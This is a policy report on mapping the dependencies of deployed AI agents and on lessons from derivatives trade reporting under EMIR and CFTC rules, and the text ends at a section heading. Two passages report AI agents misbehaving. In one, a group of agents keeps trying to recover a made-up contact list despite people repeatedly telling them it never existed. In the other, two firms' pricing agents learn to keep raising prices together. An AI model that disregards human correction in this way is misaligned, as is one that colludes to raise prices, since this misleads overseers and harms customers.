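# Interconnection reporting and dependency mapping for deployed AI agents

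## What would a map of AI agent dependencies show?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps, and it can act through outside services or other agents. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and many of these agents rely on models and services that other companies run. Dependency mapping means recording which models, outside services and other agents each agent uses. Interconnection reporting means sending those records to an authority that can combine them. No authority currently has a full record of these dependencies. This matters because a fault at one supplier can stop or mislead agents at firms that have no contract with it.

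### One task, several suppliers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A large language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

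In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney the following week and two nights in a hotel near a conference. The assistant searches the web for the conference's dates and venue, then passes the request to another agent, which books the trip.

Even this small job can involve several companies. The deployer is the company that uses the assistant and is responsible for it, and it may well rent the model from another company, the developer. The web search is a tool, which is an outside function or service that an agent can call. A payment service would be another tool. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that saves programmers from writing a new connection for every tool. When the assistant hands over the booking, it makes an agent-to-agent call, in which the assistant is the calling side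 and the booking agent is the called side. If a travel company runs the booking agent, that agent may use a model the contractor's employer has never heard of.

Long chains of agents are still uncommon. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected agents across business functions. But they also found specialist suppliers selling finished agents as a service, which lets a firm deploy an agent without its own technical staff. For now, a hidden dependency is therefore more likely to be inside an agent a firm has bought than at the far end of a long chain.

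### The dependency graph

One component depends on another if a failure or change in the second can affect the first. An agent calls its direct dependencies itself and reaches its indirect dependencies through another supplier. A dependency graph shows agents, models, tools and organisations as points, with arrows between them to show which depends on which.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, define such a map formally for banks, which already keep inventories of their statistical models. Each node is a registered agent, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails a behavioural test, their rule blocks every other agent that has the failed one somewhere upstream. They prove that the rule blocks exactly the descendants of the failed agents, meaning all the agents reachable from them by following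 the arrows. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, the failure of one trade-execution agent blocked six others and left ten running.

The proof is sound, but it shows only which agents are downstream of a failure, not that all six would have produced bad results. The framework also requires a graph without loops, but real agents often create loops by calling each other back and forth. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle this by treating each round of a loop as a separate copy of the agent, up to a fixed number of rounds. Listing the downstream agents does not require this, since a search can skip any agent it has already visited.

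### Six agents and two models

Suppose six firms each run one agent. Agents 1 and 2 call model M. Agents 3, 4 and 5 call an agent sold by a vendor, V, and V's agent calls M. Agent 6 calls a different model, N.

| Agents | Direct supplier | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | M | M |
| 3, 4 and 5 | V | M |
| 6 | N | N |

M supports five of the six agents, two directly and three through V. Firms 3, 4 and 5 can each truthfully name V as their supplier without knowing what V uses. Even a survey of all six deployers would therefore miss the link from V to M, and so miss three of the five agents that depend on M.

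A concentration index expresses the difference as one number. It is the sum of the suppliers' squared shares, and the squaring gives large suppliers more weight. The index equals 1 when everyone relies on a single supplier and 1/n when n suppliers have equal shares. Competition authorities use the same measure, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge how far a few firms dominate a market.

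For direct suppliers, the shares are 2/6 for M, 3/6 for V and 1/6 for N:

(2/6)² + (3/6)² + (1/6)² = 14/36, or 0.39.

For underlying models, M has 5/6 and N has 1/6:

(5/6)² + (1/6)² = 26/36, or 0.72.

An even split among three suppliers would give 0.33, so the market looks fairly balanced when measured by direct links, but one supplier dominates at the level of models. The two figures can also move separately. If V switched from M to N, N would support four agents and M two, and the index for underlying models would fall to 20/36, or 0.56. The index for direct suppliers would stay at 0.39, and firms 3, 4 and 5 would have changed models without doing anything.

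The example is invented, though outside measurements also point to heavy reliance on a few model families. It also counts every agent equally, when agent 6 might handle more business than the other five together. A regulator could instead weight the shares by transactions or money at stake, which might change them greatly even though the dependencies are the same.

### Three uses for a map

The simplest use of the map is to find which agents a supplier's failure could affect. The arrows lead back from M to agents 1 to 5, and from V to agents 3, 4 and 5. To trace them, a regulator needs only the names of each deployer's suppliers and of those suppliers' own suppliers. Without information about substitutes, though, the map gives only an upper limit on the damage. If V keeps N on standby and can switch quickly, an outage at M stops only agents 1 and 2.

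Finding out who shares a flawed model version requires a more detailed record, because a developer may offer several versions of a model at once. Suppose the flaw is in the newest version of M, which agent 2 and V both use, while agent 1 has stayed on an older one. Four of the five agents that depend on M then have the flaw (2, 3, 4 and 5). They may all appear to work normally, with no outage to alert anyone. The record needs dates as well as version names. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a provider can change a model on its own schedule, so a bank may be running a different model from the one it checked the day before.

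In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, explain why a shared version deserves separate attention. They distinguish common exposure, in which one faulty model affects all of its users at once, from contagion, in which trouble passes from agent to agent along the links between them. Faults in unrelated models tend to average out as the number of agents grows, but adding more agents that use the same model does not dilute a fault in that model. If five agents used five unrelated models, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all five were flawed would be one in ten billion. If they shared one such model, the chance would be 1 in 100.

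Models listed separately on a map can still have related faults. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Treating M and N as fully independent would therefore understate the risk that they fail together.

The most demanding use is to trace how an error travelled. In Reid and colleagues' example of a business trip, the assistant sends the booking agent a plain-text request that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Both agents are working and neither supplier has failed. A dependency graph would show that the assistant relies on the booking agent, but only a trace, which links the records of all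 the steps that served one request, would show the step at which the booking agent chose the wrong airport. When several companies run the agents, each may hold only its own part of that trace.

Some errors also spread without one agent calling another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' official summary of the Australian study, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The other agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest of the group took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and they tried to recover it even though people repeatedly told them there had never been one. A record of calls alone would not have shown the file that spread the mistake.

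### What a map cannot show

Even a complete map would be of little help in predicting how agents will behave. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term "emergent behaviour" for system behaviour that cannot be deduced from the behaviour of the individual components. For example, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes two companies' agents that watch each other's prices. One raises its price by a dollar, the other matches it, and both learn to keep raising prices, so customers pay more. Neither agent calls the other, and the two need not share a supplier, so an ordinary dependency graph would show no link between them.

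Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In one of their models, agents pay more attention to each other when conditions are bad. Their behavior then becomes correlated even if no two of them use the same AI model, and spreading them over more suppliers does not help. Agents 5 and 6 in the example share no supplier, but they could still rush to sell the same asset on the same day. The strength of this effect in practice is unknown, because Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration, but their model is enough to show that a low concentration index does not make a system safe.

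Their policy conclusion also suggests a limit to what reporting can achieve. In their models, monitoring cannot remove the risk that comes from a shared model, and the only way to remove it is to limit shared dependence in advance. A map could show a regulator where the dependence lies, but someone would still have to act on that information.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in the United States shows what it is like to face these questions without a map. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 12 November 2026, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), or on 11 November, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours.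 A software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed payments on 16 November, and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network went down the next day.

Officials soon had to say whether the failures were linked. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hackers or any hostile state, according to ABC News' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026). Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin first suggested on television that AI might be responsible, and later told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries were not responsible.

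The failures could be linked by a common attacker, by a shared component, or because one failure caused another. A dependency map would help with the last two, but a list of suppliers would not reveal a common attacker. The JPMorgan Chase bug did spread. ABC News reported trouble at several other financial institutions and at the money transfer service Zelle. The other published causes look separate. Microsoft blamed a defect it had introduced in July, combined with a surge in traffic while nearly 14% of capacity was already offline. The FAA's first findings pointed to two sites flooding its network with data, and a contractor had been installing a new router at one of them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, connected the NSA's outage to urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language in which AI had recently helped find security flaws.

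So coincidence is a reasonable reading, and Gioino (2026) reported in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that the research chief of the outage tracker Downdetector also leaned towards it. But outsiders had to piece that reading together from separate statements. Each organisation had explained its own failure, Hanson noted, and no federal agency had published an account that examined them together. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel for studying major incidents, had been without members since January 2025. Even when it had members, it could not compel evidence, and none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage.

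None of the published causes was a failing AI agent, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its outage. The episode is therefore evidence of missing records rather than of the dangers of agents. If agents at several banks began to fail in the same week, officials would face the same questions with even less information, because many of the firms involved could not name the model behind the agent they had bought.

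Financial regulators faced a similar gap in 2008, when they could not see which firms would lose money on derivatives if another firm collapsed. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In response, G20 governments required firms to report these trades to central databases called trade repositories.

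## What did derivatives trade repositories achieve, and where did their data fail?

Most of the derivatives that worried regulators in 2008 were contracts that two firms had negotiated without an exchange. Each firm kept its own records, and nobody combined them. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, it was party to hundreds of thousands of these contracts. Its trading partners could work out their own losses, but neither they nor the authorities could tell how much everyone else would lose or which firm might fail next.

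The insurer AIG posed a related problem. It had sold many large banks credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Each bank knew what protection it had bought but not how many others relied on AIG, so it could have drawn only its own link to AIG in a dependency graph. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

The G20 leaders agreed on the reporting duty in September 2009. The United States wrote it into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, began to apply it in December 2012. The EU passed the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) in 2012, and EU firms began reporting in February 2014. Even with the financial crisis so recent, reporting took more than three years to begin in the US and more than four in the EU.

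### From a trade to a regulator

Suppose a bank in Paris and an insurer in Munich agree to an interest rate swap on a Monday. For five years, the insurer will pay a fixed rate on €10 million, and the bank will pay a rate that moves with the market. According to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), both parties must report the swap to a repository by the end of Tuesday. Either can pay another company to send the report, but remains legally responsible for the reporting.

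The report names both parties by their legal entity identifiers (LEIs) and gives the type of product, the amount, the time of the trade and the date the swap ends. It also includes a trade identifier that should be the same in both parties' reports. The repository first checks that it can read the file and then that each record has the required fields in the required form. It rejects any file or record that fails, and compares the bank's report with the insurer's.

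Over the five years, the parties must also report the swap's updated value and any change to its terms. The repository compiles all the reports into a list of every event in each contract's life and a daily snapshot of the contracts still open. ESMA can see all the data. The French and German supervisors see the trades of firms they supervise, and the EU's energy regulator sees only derivatives on energy and emission allowances.

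In 2025, the daily snapshot held about 35 million records, and repositories received about 53 million new or updated records a day. ESMA counted 184,000 reporting firms.

### What analysts found in the data

On 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank unexpectedly removed its limit on how far the Swiss franc could rise against the euro. Five Bank of England researchers used the shock to test whether repository data could show how a market behaved under stress (Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues, 2017, *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*). They started with five months of currency records from the largest of the EU's six repositories, about 100 million rows of trading activity. After keeping only recent trades in the franc and removing duplicates, they had 380,000.

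About 98% of the trading by value involved at least one of 16 large dealers, and thousands of smaller firms were linked mainly through them. The franc rose by nearly 41% against the euro in 20 minutes, then settled about 14% above its old level. In the first 15 minutes, the dealers traded little with their clients, which may have made the price swing worse. The market also became more fragmented. The main trading links in euro–franc forwards (agreements to exchange the currencies at a later date) formed about three separate clusters on an average day before the shock, and about four and a half in the following weeks.

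The researchers could reach these findings only because the reports named both parties to each trade. They still saw only part of the market, which they estimated at more than half, because the Bank's access depended mainly on whether one party was in the UK.

The collapse of Archegos, a US firm that managed one family's wealth, is a closer parallel to hidden shared dependence. Archegos bet on a handful of stocks through total return swaps, in which a bank pays its client if a share price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. It placed similar bets with several banks, and none knew how much it had bet with the others. When the stocks fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost more than $10 billion.

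ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) reconstructed the positions that Archegos held with eight EU firms. The data contained warning signs well before Archegos collapsed. Its reported exposure grew by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five stocks accounted for 80% of its bets on rising prices, and its position in one of them reached 35 times its August 2020 level.

But the analysts already knew which name to look for, and they saw only part of Archegos's trading. Archegos had done most of its EMIR-reported trading through UK banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020. US rules did not require reports of such swaps until November 2021. The trade publication Risk.net found bank risk officers sceptical that the data would prevent a repeat. Its article *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* noted that only supervisors could see reports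 on individual firms, so the banks that dealt with Archegos could not have used them.

The third case shows the value of joining repository data to other records. In autumn 2022, the prices of UK government bonds (gilts) fell so quickly that the Bank of England intervened. Pension funds and their managers had used swaps and borrowed money to increase their exposure to gilts, and as prices fell they had to sell gilts to raise cash. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) combined EMIR swap data with records of gilt trades and of repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. LEIs made it possible to match firms across all three datasets.

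Pinter estimated that pension funds, insurers and their managers sold more than £36 billion of gilts in three weeks. Three firms made over 70% of the group's sales to the main dealers. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) attributed about half of the fall in gilt prices to forced sales. Firms with larger swap positions before the crisis sold more, but the link was not statistically significant once Pinter controlled for their repo borrowing. An analyst with only the repository data could therefore have wrongly blamed the swaps.

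All three studies were done after the event, but supervisors have also used the data during crises. According to ESMA, they checked it almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022–2023, and in 2023 they searched it for firms that might suffer from the trouble at US regional banks. This is good evidence that supervisors can use the data to answer the questions they have under pressure, but weaker evidence that they made better decisions as a result.

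### Data that regulators could not use

The best-known failure involved the "London Whale", a JPMorgan Chase trader whose bets on credit derivatives cost the bank about $6 billion in 2012. In March 2013, Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said that staff "currently cannot find the London Whale" in the agency's data, according to the government technology magazine GCN (2013), which cited the CFTC's transcript.

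The quotation is genuine, but O'Malia was one commissioner passing on what staff had said, and the agency had made no such finding. The remark may also have been partly figurative, because the Whale built up the position before reporting began. But the CFTC had in fact rushed out its rules without specifying a format for firms' data. O'Malia said that none of the agency's programs could load the data without crashing, according to The OTC Space's *CFTC drowning in new data, O’Malia says* (2013). A year later, he told a conference that the agency still could not use the data to measure risk, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*.

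The EU did specify its fields, but firms filled them in differently. In a currency forward, each party buys one currency and sells another, so it is unclear which of them is the "buyer". ESMA issued a rule based on the alphabetical order of the currency codes, but Cielinska and colleagues found that some firms seemed to follow a different rule. They also found a large firm that had reported 11:59 pm as the time of every trade. An automatic check would accept this because it is a valid time. The error was noticed because the other parties had reported different times for the same trades.

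The reports had no fields for some important facts. Traders in the franc had bought options designed to expire if the Swiss limit disappeared, but the reports did not distinguish these from ordinary options. The data also only partly showed which companies belonged to the same group. Reports had a flag for trades within a group, but firms used it inconsistently, so the researchers also had to match names and check by hand to sort about 9,000 firms into groups.

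Missing reports are harder to study than wrong ones. Cielinska and colleagues found some trades that appeared in the daily snapshots but not in the lists of events, and others that appeared only in the lists. A regulator can also spot a gap when only one party to a trade has reported it. If neither party reports it, nothing in the database shows that the trade exists.

Other records had gone out of date. The value of a swap changes with the market, so an old valuation can hide a large loss. Supervisors most need current values in a crisis, when prices move fastest. A wrong end date can make an expired contract look open or an open one look expired.

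Fragmentation made all of these problems worse. Firms could choose among six EU repositories, so an authority had to combine files from all six to see a bank's whole position. Cielinska and colleagues used data from only one and warned that their results might be biased, because certain types of firm may have preferred certain repositories.

The EU also began without strict checks on incoming data. ESMA told repositories to start rejecting incorrect reports only in December 2014, ten months after reporting began, and it added further checks in November 2015. By the end of that year, repositories had received almost 27 billion reports. Cielinska and colleagues thought firms were unlikely ever to resubmit the older ones to meet the new standard.

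### The 2024 rewrite

New EU reporting rules took effect on 29 April 2024 under a reform called EMIR REFIT, after firms and repositories had 18 months to prepare. The rules revised the reporting fields to match international standards and added a field for the entity legally responsible for each report. They also introduced a global code for derivatives that lacked a standard securities identifier, and required a single file format at every stage from the reporting firm to the authority.

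Even so, repositories rejected 20% of individual records when the new rules took effect, up from an average of 1.4% before the change, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025). By February 2025, the rate was between 1% and 2.5%, still slightly above the old average. Records now had to pass different checks, so the comparison does not mean that the rewrite failed. But a rejected record leaves a gap until the firm corrects it, and ESMA expects a rate close to zero.

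Some repositories delivered important functions late, including the comparison of reports held at different repositories. There were also faults in the delivery of data to authorities, mostly at one repository.

About 12 million open derivatives signed under the old rules, or 36% of the daily snapshot, lacked information that the new rules required. Firms had until October 2024 to update them. They did much of the work at the start, slowed down over the summer and sped up again just before the deadline. In February 2025, 2% were still not updated, or about 240,000 contracts if that share applies to the original 12 million. Many of these crossed national borders, which made enforcement harder because several authorities had to be involved.

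### How good is the data now?

ESMA's two latest annual reports show clear progress on most of the errors described above.

| Share of open derivatives with this problem | End of 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No valuation | 12.6% | About 10% |
| Outdated valuation | 16.2% | Under 5% |
| Missing or implausible end date | Just over 10% | About 2% |
| Wrong entity named as responsible for the report | 1.4% | 0.6% (January 2026) |

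An end date counts as implausible if it makes the contract longer than 51 years. The table does not show that the share of open derivatives with no reported value rose above 25% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling again. That share is still about one in ten, more than a decade after EU reporting began.

Improving the data has taken sustained effort. ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, it found that the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases, or 65%. ESMA attributes most of the improvement to this follow-up, but firms were also getting used to the new format during the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate. Fines probably played little part, since in 2024 national authorities fined one firm €90,000 for breaking the EMIR reporting rules and took only one other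 formal measure.

The remaining errors limit what authorities can do. ESMA's report on 2025 describes poor data quality as a significant obstacle for the European Central Bank staff who monitor risks from derivatives.

### What carries over to AI agents

An authority that collected agent dependencies before settling the fields would repeat the CFTC's mistake. If it changed the fields later, it would also have to get firms to update their old records, as ESMA did with the 12 million derivatives. The fields also need precise definitions. In the earlier example of six agents, firms 3, 4 and 5 buy an agent from vendor V, and that agent runs on model M. If a form asked for the "AI provider", a firm that knew about M could reasonably enter either name, much as either party to a currency forward could call itself the buyer. Separate fields for the agent's vendor and the model's developer would remove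 the ambiguity, provided firms could also say they did not know.

Reports would be worth checking on arrival from the first day. A central database could reject a report that omitted the model version or named one the developer had never released. It would miss a firm entering last month's version by mistake, because that error, like the trades stamped 11:59 pm, passes a format check. Somebody has to work with the data to notice it. The Bank of England researchers found many of the problems in their data by trying to answer a real question. A regulator could run a small trial in the same way, asking which agents would stop if model M failed, before it required thousands of firms to report.

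Swaps last far longer than many of the connections agents make. The swap between the Paris bank and the Munich insurer lasts five years, so a report that arrives the next day, or a correction made a month later, still describes a live contract. An agent's call to a search tool may last a second. A deployer's contract with a supplier can last for years and could be reported much like a swap, but that report would not show which tools the agent used on a particular day.

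Swaps also have a standard form. The parties agree on an amount, a price and an end date, which fit into fixed fields. The travel assistant described earlier sent its booking agent a plain-text request, and the mistake arose from what the request left out. Fields for the two agents' names and the time of the call would not have captured that omission.

EMIR can require each party to a swap to name the other because they have a contract with each other. Firms 3, 4 and 5 have no contract with the developer of M, so the authority would have to require either V or the developer of M to report the link from V to M.

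## Should one side of an interaction report it, or both?

An authority could ask vendor V, the developer of model M, or both to report the link between them. Swap regulators faced the same choice. The United States chose single-sided reporting, in which one party reports each swap, and the EU chose dual-sided reporting, in which both do.

### One report or two

The CFTC's rules rank the parties to a swap to determine which one reports it. A swap dealer reports its trades with an ordinary company, and two parties of equal rank agree on which of them will report. If the trade takes place on a regulated platform, the platform files the first report. The other party files nothing, but it must tell the reporting party about any error it notices. The reporting party must also periodically compare the repository's record of its open swaps with its own books. This catches errors introduced on the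 way into the repository, but not errors in the reporting party's own books, because both records will contain the same mistake.

In the EU, the other party's report can expose such a mistake. If the Munich insurer in the earlier example enters €100 million instead of €10 million, its figure will not match the one in the Paris bank's report. The repository cannot determine which figure is right, but it can alert both firms to the mismatch.

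The EU system makes an exception for derivatives that a financial firm agrees off-exchange with a small non-financial company. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) explains that the financial firm alone is legally responsible for reporting both sides of these trades. Under this arrangement, called delegated reporting, the financial firm writes both reports, and the company only has to supply details that the financial firm could not be expected to have.

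### Pairing and matching

Two firms may agree several similar swaps on the same day, so a repository cannot rely on names, dates and amounts to match the two reports of one trade. It uses the shared trade identifier instead. This unique transaction identifier (UTI) is a code of up to 52 characters that starts with the LEI of the organisation that created it.

Only one organisation can create the code, or the swap would have two codes. If the trade goes through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and guarantees payment, the clearing house creates it. Otherwise, the trading platform usually does or, if there is none, whichever party the two agree on. If they cannot agree, international guidance assigns the task to the party whose LEI sorts first when both LEIs are spelled backwards. That party must send the code to the other before the other's report is due.

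The repository then works in two steps, pairing and matching. Pairing uses the two parties' identifiers and the trade identifier, according to ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021). The repository looks for a second report with the same trade identifier and the parties in reverse order. If it finds one, it moves on to matching, which compares the other details of the two reports. If the insurer mistypes one character of the trade identifier, pairing fails and the repository never compares the amounts.

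### How often the two reports agreed

The first widely quoted figures on pairing and matching came from a freedom of information request to ESMA. A-Team Insight's *EMIR and MiFID Transaction Reporting Challenges Continue to Trouble Firms and Regulators* reported that 86% of trades paired and 40% matched in February 2019, and WatersTechnology's *Less Than Half of Trade Reports Match Under EMIR* gave the same matching rate. ESMA's annual reports later gave much lower figures for pairing. Cappitech's *ESMA Publishes Data Quality Findings for EMIR and SFTR* dates these figures to February 2020 and January 2021, and Cappitech's *ESMA EMIR Report Shows Pairing & Matching Continue to be Low* covers the following year.

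| Date | Share paired | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 86% | Average disclosed on request |
| February 2020 | 40% | ESMA's three-field test on open derivatives |
| January 2021 | 53% | Same test |
| During 2021 | About 60% | Same test, after UK firms had left |
| December 2024 | 79.5% | Open trades with the same identifier from both parties |
| End of 2025 | About 88–90% | Open records that ESMA did not flag as unpaired |

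The fall from 86% to 40% in a year does not mean that reporting collapsed. For the later figures, ESMA ran its own pairing test on all derivatives open on a given day, excluding those with a party outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which has no duty to report. Open derivatives can include old contracts that one firm has closed and the other has forgotten, which will never pair. Delegated reporting, where one firm reports for both sides, pushes the rates up because the two reports should always agree. A-Team Insight could not tell whether the 2019 matching rate included delegated reports.

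A fall in the number of unpaired derivatives can also overstate how much reporting has improved. About 20 million open derivatives were unpaired at the end of 2020, and ESMA put the number at around 5 million in its review of 2021. But UK firms, which had held about half of all open contracts, had stopped reporting to the EU, and the share of derivatives that paired had risen only from 53% to about 60%.

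The recent improvement is more convincing. Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* reports that 33.91% of trades lacked a common identifier in May 2024, just after the new rules took effect, and 20.5% in December. ESMA's latest report puts unpaired reports at 10–12% by the end of 2025. It gives no matching rate for derivatives but gives one for repos and securities loans, which firms report under a similar law, the Securities Financing Transactions Regulation (SFTR). In late 2025, about 28% of those reports were unpaired, and collateral details failed to match in around 65% of cases.

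Most of the disagreements seem to start with the firms. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022) compared 11 large firms' own records with what three repositories had stored, more than 20 million records in all. For eight firms, over 99% of their records were in the repository. The other three scored lower mainly because they had sent ESMA records from outside the test period.

Some reports went unmatched because a firm had failed to report, and others because the two firms disagreed about what to count. One might report 1,000 separate trades while the other reported a single combined position, leaving 999 reports unmatched. In 2020, ESMA found 3.2 to 3.7 million open derivatives for which one firm had reported trades with another that reported none in return, or 8–9% of the derivatives that should have had two reports. A single-sided system would not have revealed this. But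 the firm with no matching reports was not always at fault, because some of its partners had reported more than the law required. ESMA says it cannot assign this kind of error to one party in advance, so supervisors may have to question both, sometimes in two countries.

### Why so few reports match in full

The matching rate can be low even when the data are fairly accurate. Suppose two reports have ten fields to compare, and each field agrees 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of pairs would fail to match.

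According to A-Team Insight, the EU comparison covered 47 fields. If errors were independent, a 40% matching rate would mean that each field agreed about 98% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, because a firm that misunderstands one field often misunderstands several. In the ten-field example, if all the errors fell in the same 5% of pairs, 95% of pairs would match. The matching rate depends heavily on how many fields the regulator compares and which ones. ESMA now plans to be more lenient about mismatches in the name of the underlying index, because firms type that field as free text.

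### Estimating what neither side reported

Reports from both sides also make it possible to estimate how many interactions neither side reported. Suppose that in one week the calling sides report 900 agent interactions, the called sides report 800, and 720 interactions appear in both sets of reports. Together they reported 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different interactions.

The called sides' reports can serve as a test of the calling sides, which reported 720 of those 800 interactions, or 90%. If the calling sides also caught 90% of all the others, their 900 reports are 90% of the true total:

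900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000.

So about 20 interactions were missed by both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that an interaction missing from one side's records is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other side's. Shared logging software can break this assumption. Suppose another 200 calls passed through a popular connector that failed to log them at either end. The true total is then 1,200 calls, and neither side recorded 220 of them. But the three reported numbers have not changed, so the formula still gives a total of 1,000, with 20 unseen. Any fault that tends to hide the same calls from both sides will make the estimate too low.

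Bad identifiers have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 120 of the 720 pairs failed to match because one side had garbled the code, only 600 would remain. The formula would then give 900 × 800 / 600 = 1,200 interactions. It would appear that neither side had reported 100 of them, when the real number of unreported interactions was 20. At the EU's 2020 pairing rate, such an estimate would have reflected bad identifiers and forgotten contracts more than missing trades.

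### The EU's attempt to cut the cost

In June 2025, ESMA asked for views on how to simplify reporting under EMIR, SFTR and MiFIR, the EU law on reporting trades in securities and some derivatives. Firms named dual-sided reporting as one of their three main costs, and for non-financial companies it was the largest. Firms spent more on finding out why two reports disagreed, contacting the other party and sending corrections than on sending the second report.

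ESMA tested three interim reforms that would all have extended compulsory delegation to every kind of firm. AMAFI (2026), a French industry association, preferred the one that would also have removed EU exchange-traded derivatives from EMIR. ESMA was concerned that this would leave gaps in the data.

In its final report of July 2026, ESMA rejected a full move to single-sided reporting because authorities would lose the independent second report they use to find errors and gaps. It recommended that financial firms report both sides of any trade with a non-financial company, whatever the company's size. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the entities that have to report but account for less than 10% of trades. For other trades, ESMA would later define which party is the "most sophisticated" and should report. It might also let two financial firms keep reporting some or all of the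 data separately.

This compromise is closer to single-sided reporting than it sounds, because when a bank writes both reports, the second is not an independent check. ESMA accepts that repositories could stop comparing the two. The repository would keep the details of both parties but could no longer use contradictions between the reports to detect errors. ESMA relies partly on a separate rule that requires the parties to compare their lists of open contracts directly. That may find many of the same errors, but the authority would not see them as they arose.

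ESMA estimates that firms could save between €250 million and €1 billion a year if all three reporting systems were merged into one, but it does not separate out the cost of the second report. The estimate also comes from scaling up a small survey by three different methods, which put current costs anywhere from about €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year. The changes need new legislation, and the merged system could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

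### Who would report an agent's call?

The cost argument is stronger for agents than for swaps because agents make so many calls. EU repositories received 13.8 billion reports of new trades, updates and other events in 2025, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026). A million agents making 100 calls a day each would make more calls than that in under five months. If both sides reported every call and 60% of the pairs matched in full, as in the ten-field example, there would be about 40 million mismatches a day, too many for people to investigate.

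The shared identifier is easier to arrange. The calling side starts the interaction, so it can generate a long random code and send it with the request, much as tracing software already does. The called side only has to store the code unchanged, but even this can go wrong. In securities reports, ESMA found that some firms had stripped leading zeros from identifiers. It also found that some pairs of timestamps were about an hour apart, which suggested badly set clocks.

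The rules would also have to define what counts as one interaction, because both sides could keep accurate records that disagree. An agent might open a connection to a tool and make 50 requests through it, which one side could log as one interaction and the other as 50. If a request times out and the agent tries again, the calling side may record two calls when the tool received only one.

The operator of a foreign tool may have no duty to report to the authority. For swaps, the EU accepts the one report it can get and does not try to pair it with another. An authority could do the same for agents, but it would need to mark these calls as not expecting a second report. Otherwise they would look like failures to report by the called side and inflate the estimate of unseen interactions. This could affect a large share of the data in a country whose firms mostly use foreign models.

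Who can report a call to an open-source tool depends on who runs the tool. If a company offers it as an online service, that company receives the call and can report it. If the deployer runs the tool on its own computers, it controls both sides, and a second report would be no more independent than one a bank files on its client's behalf. The programmers who wrote the tool would normally have no record of the call.

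Model providers look like the equivalent of the banks in delegated reporting. They are few, they have the technical staff, and they know which model version answered each request. In the six-agent example, M's developer could report that agents 1 and 2 and vendor V all use M, which would reveal the link that firms 3, 4 and 5 could not see. But the developer would not know that those three firms were behind V's requests, so V would still have to name its customers. A provider would also miss calls to tools that do not use its model. If a deployer downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer may not see any of the requests.

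Relying on a few reporters also makes each one's mistakes more serious. In the summer of 2020, one firm's misreporting greatly inflated the number of open equity contracts recorded at one EU repository, and the problem lasted until late September. A similar error by a major model provider could distort the map for thousands of deployers, with no second report to check it against.

Providers should report, but not on behalf of deployers and agent vendors. An authority could ask each provider for a list of its business customers and the model versions they use, and separately ask deployers and agent vendors to name their suppliers. If a company names a supplier that does not list it as a customer, one of the reports is wrong or incomplete. Comparing the lists every few months would preserve an independent check on each link without matching billions of individual calls.

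## Does a regulator need every interaction, or only totals?

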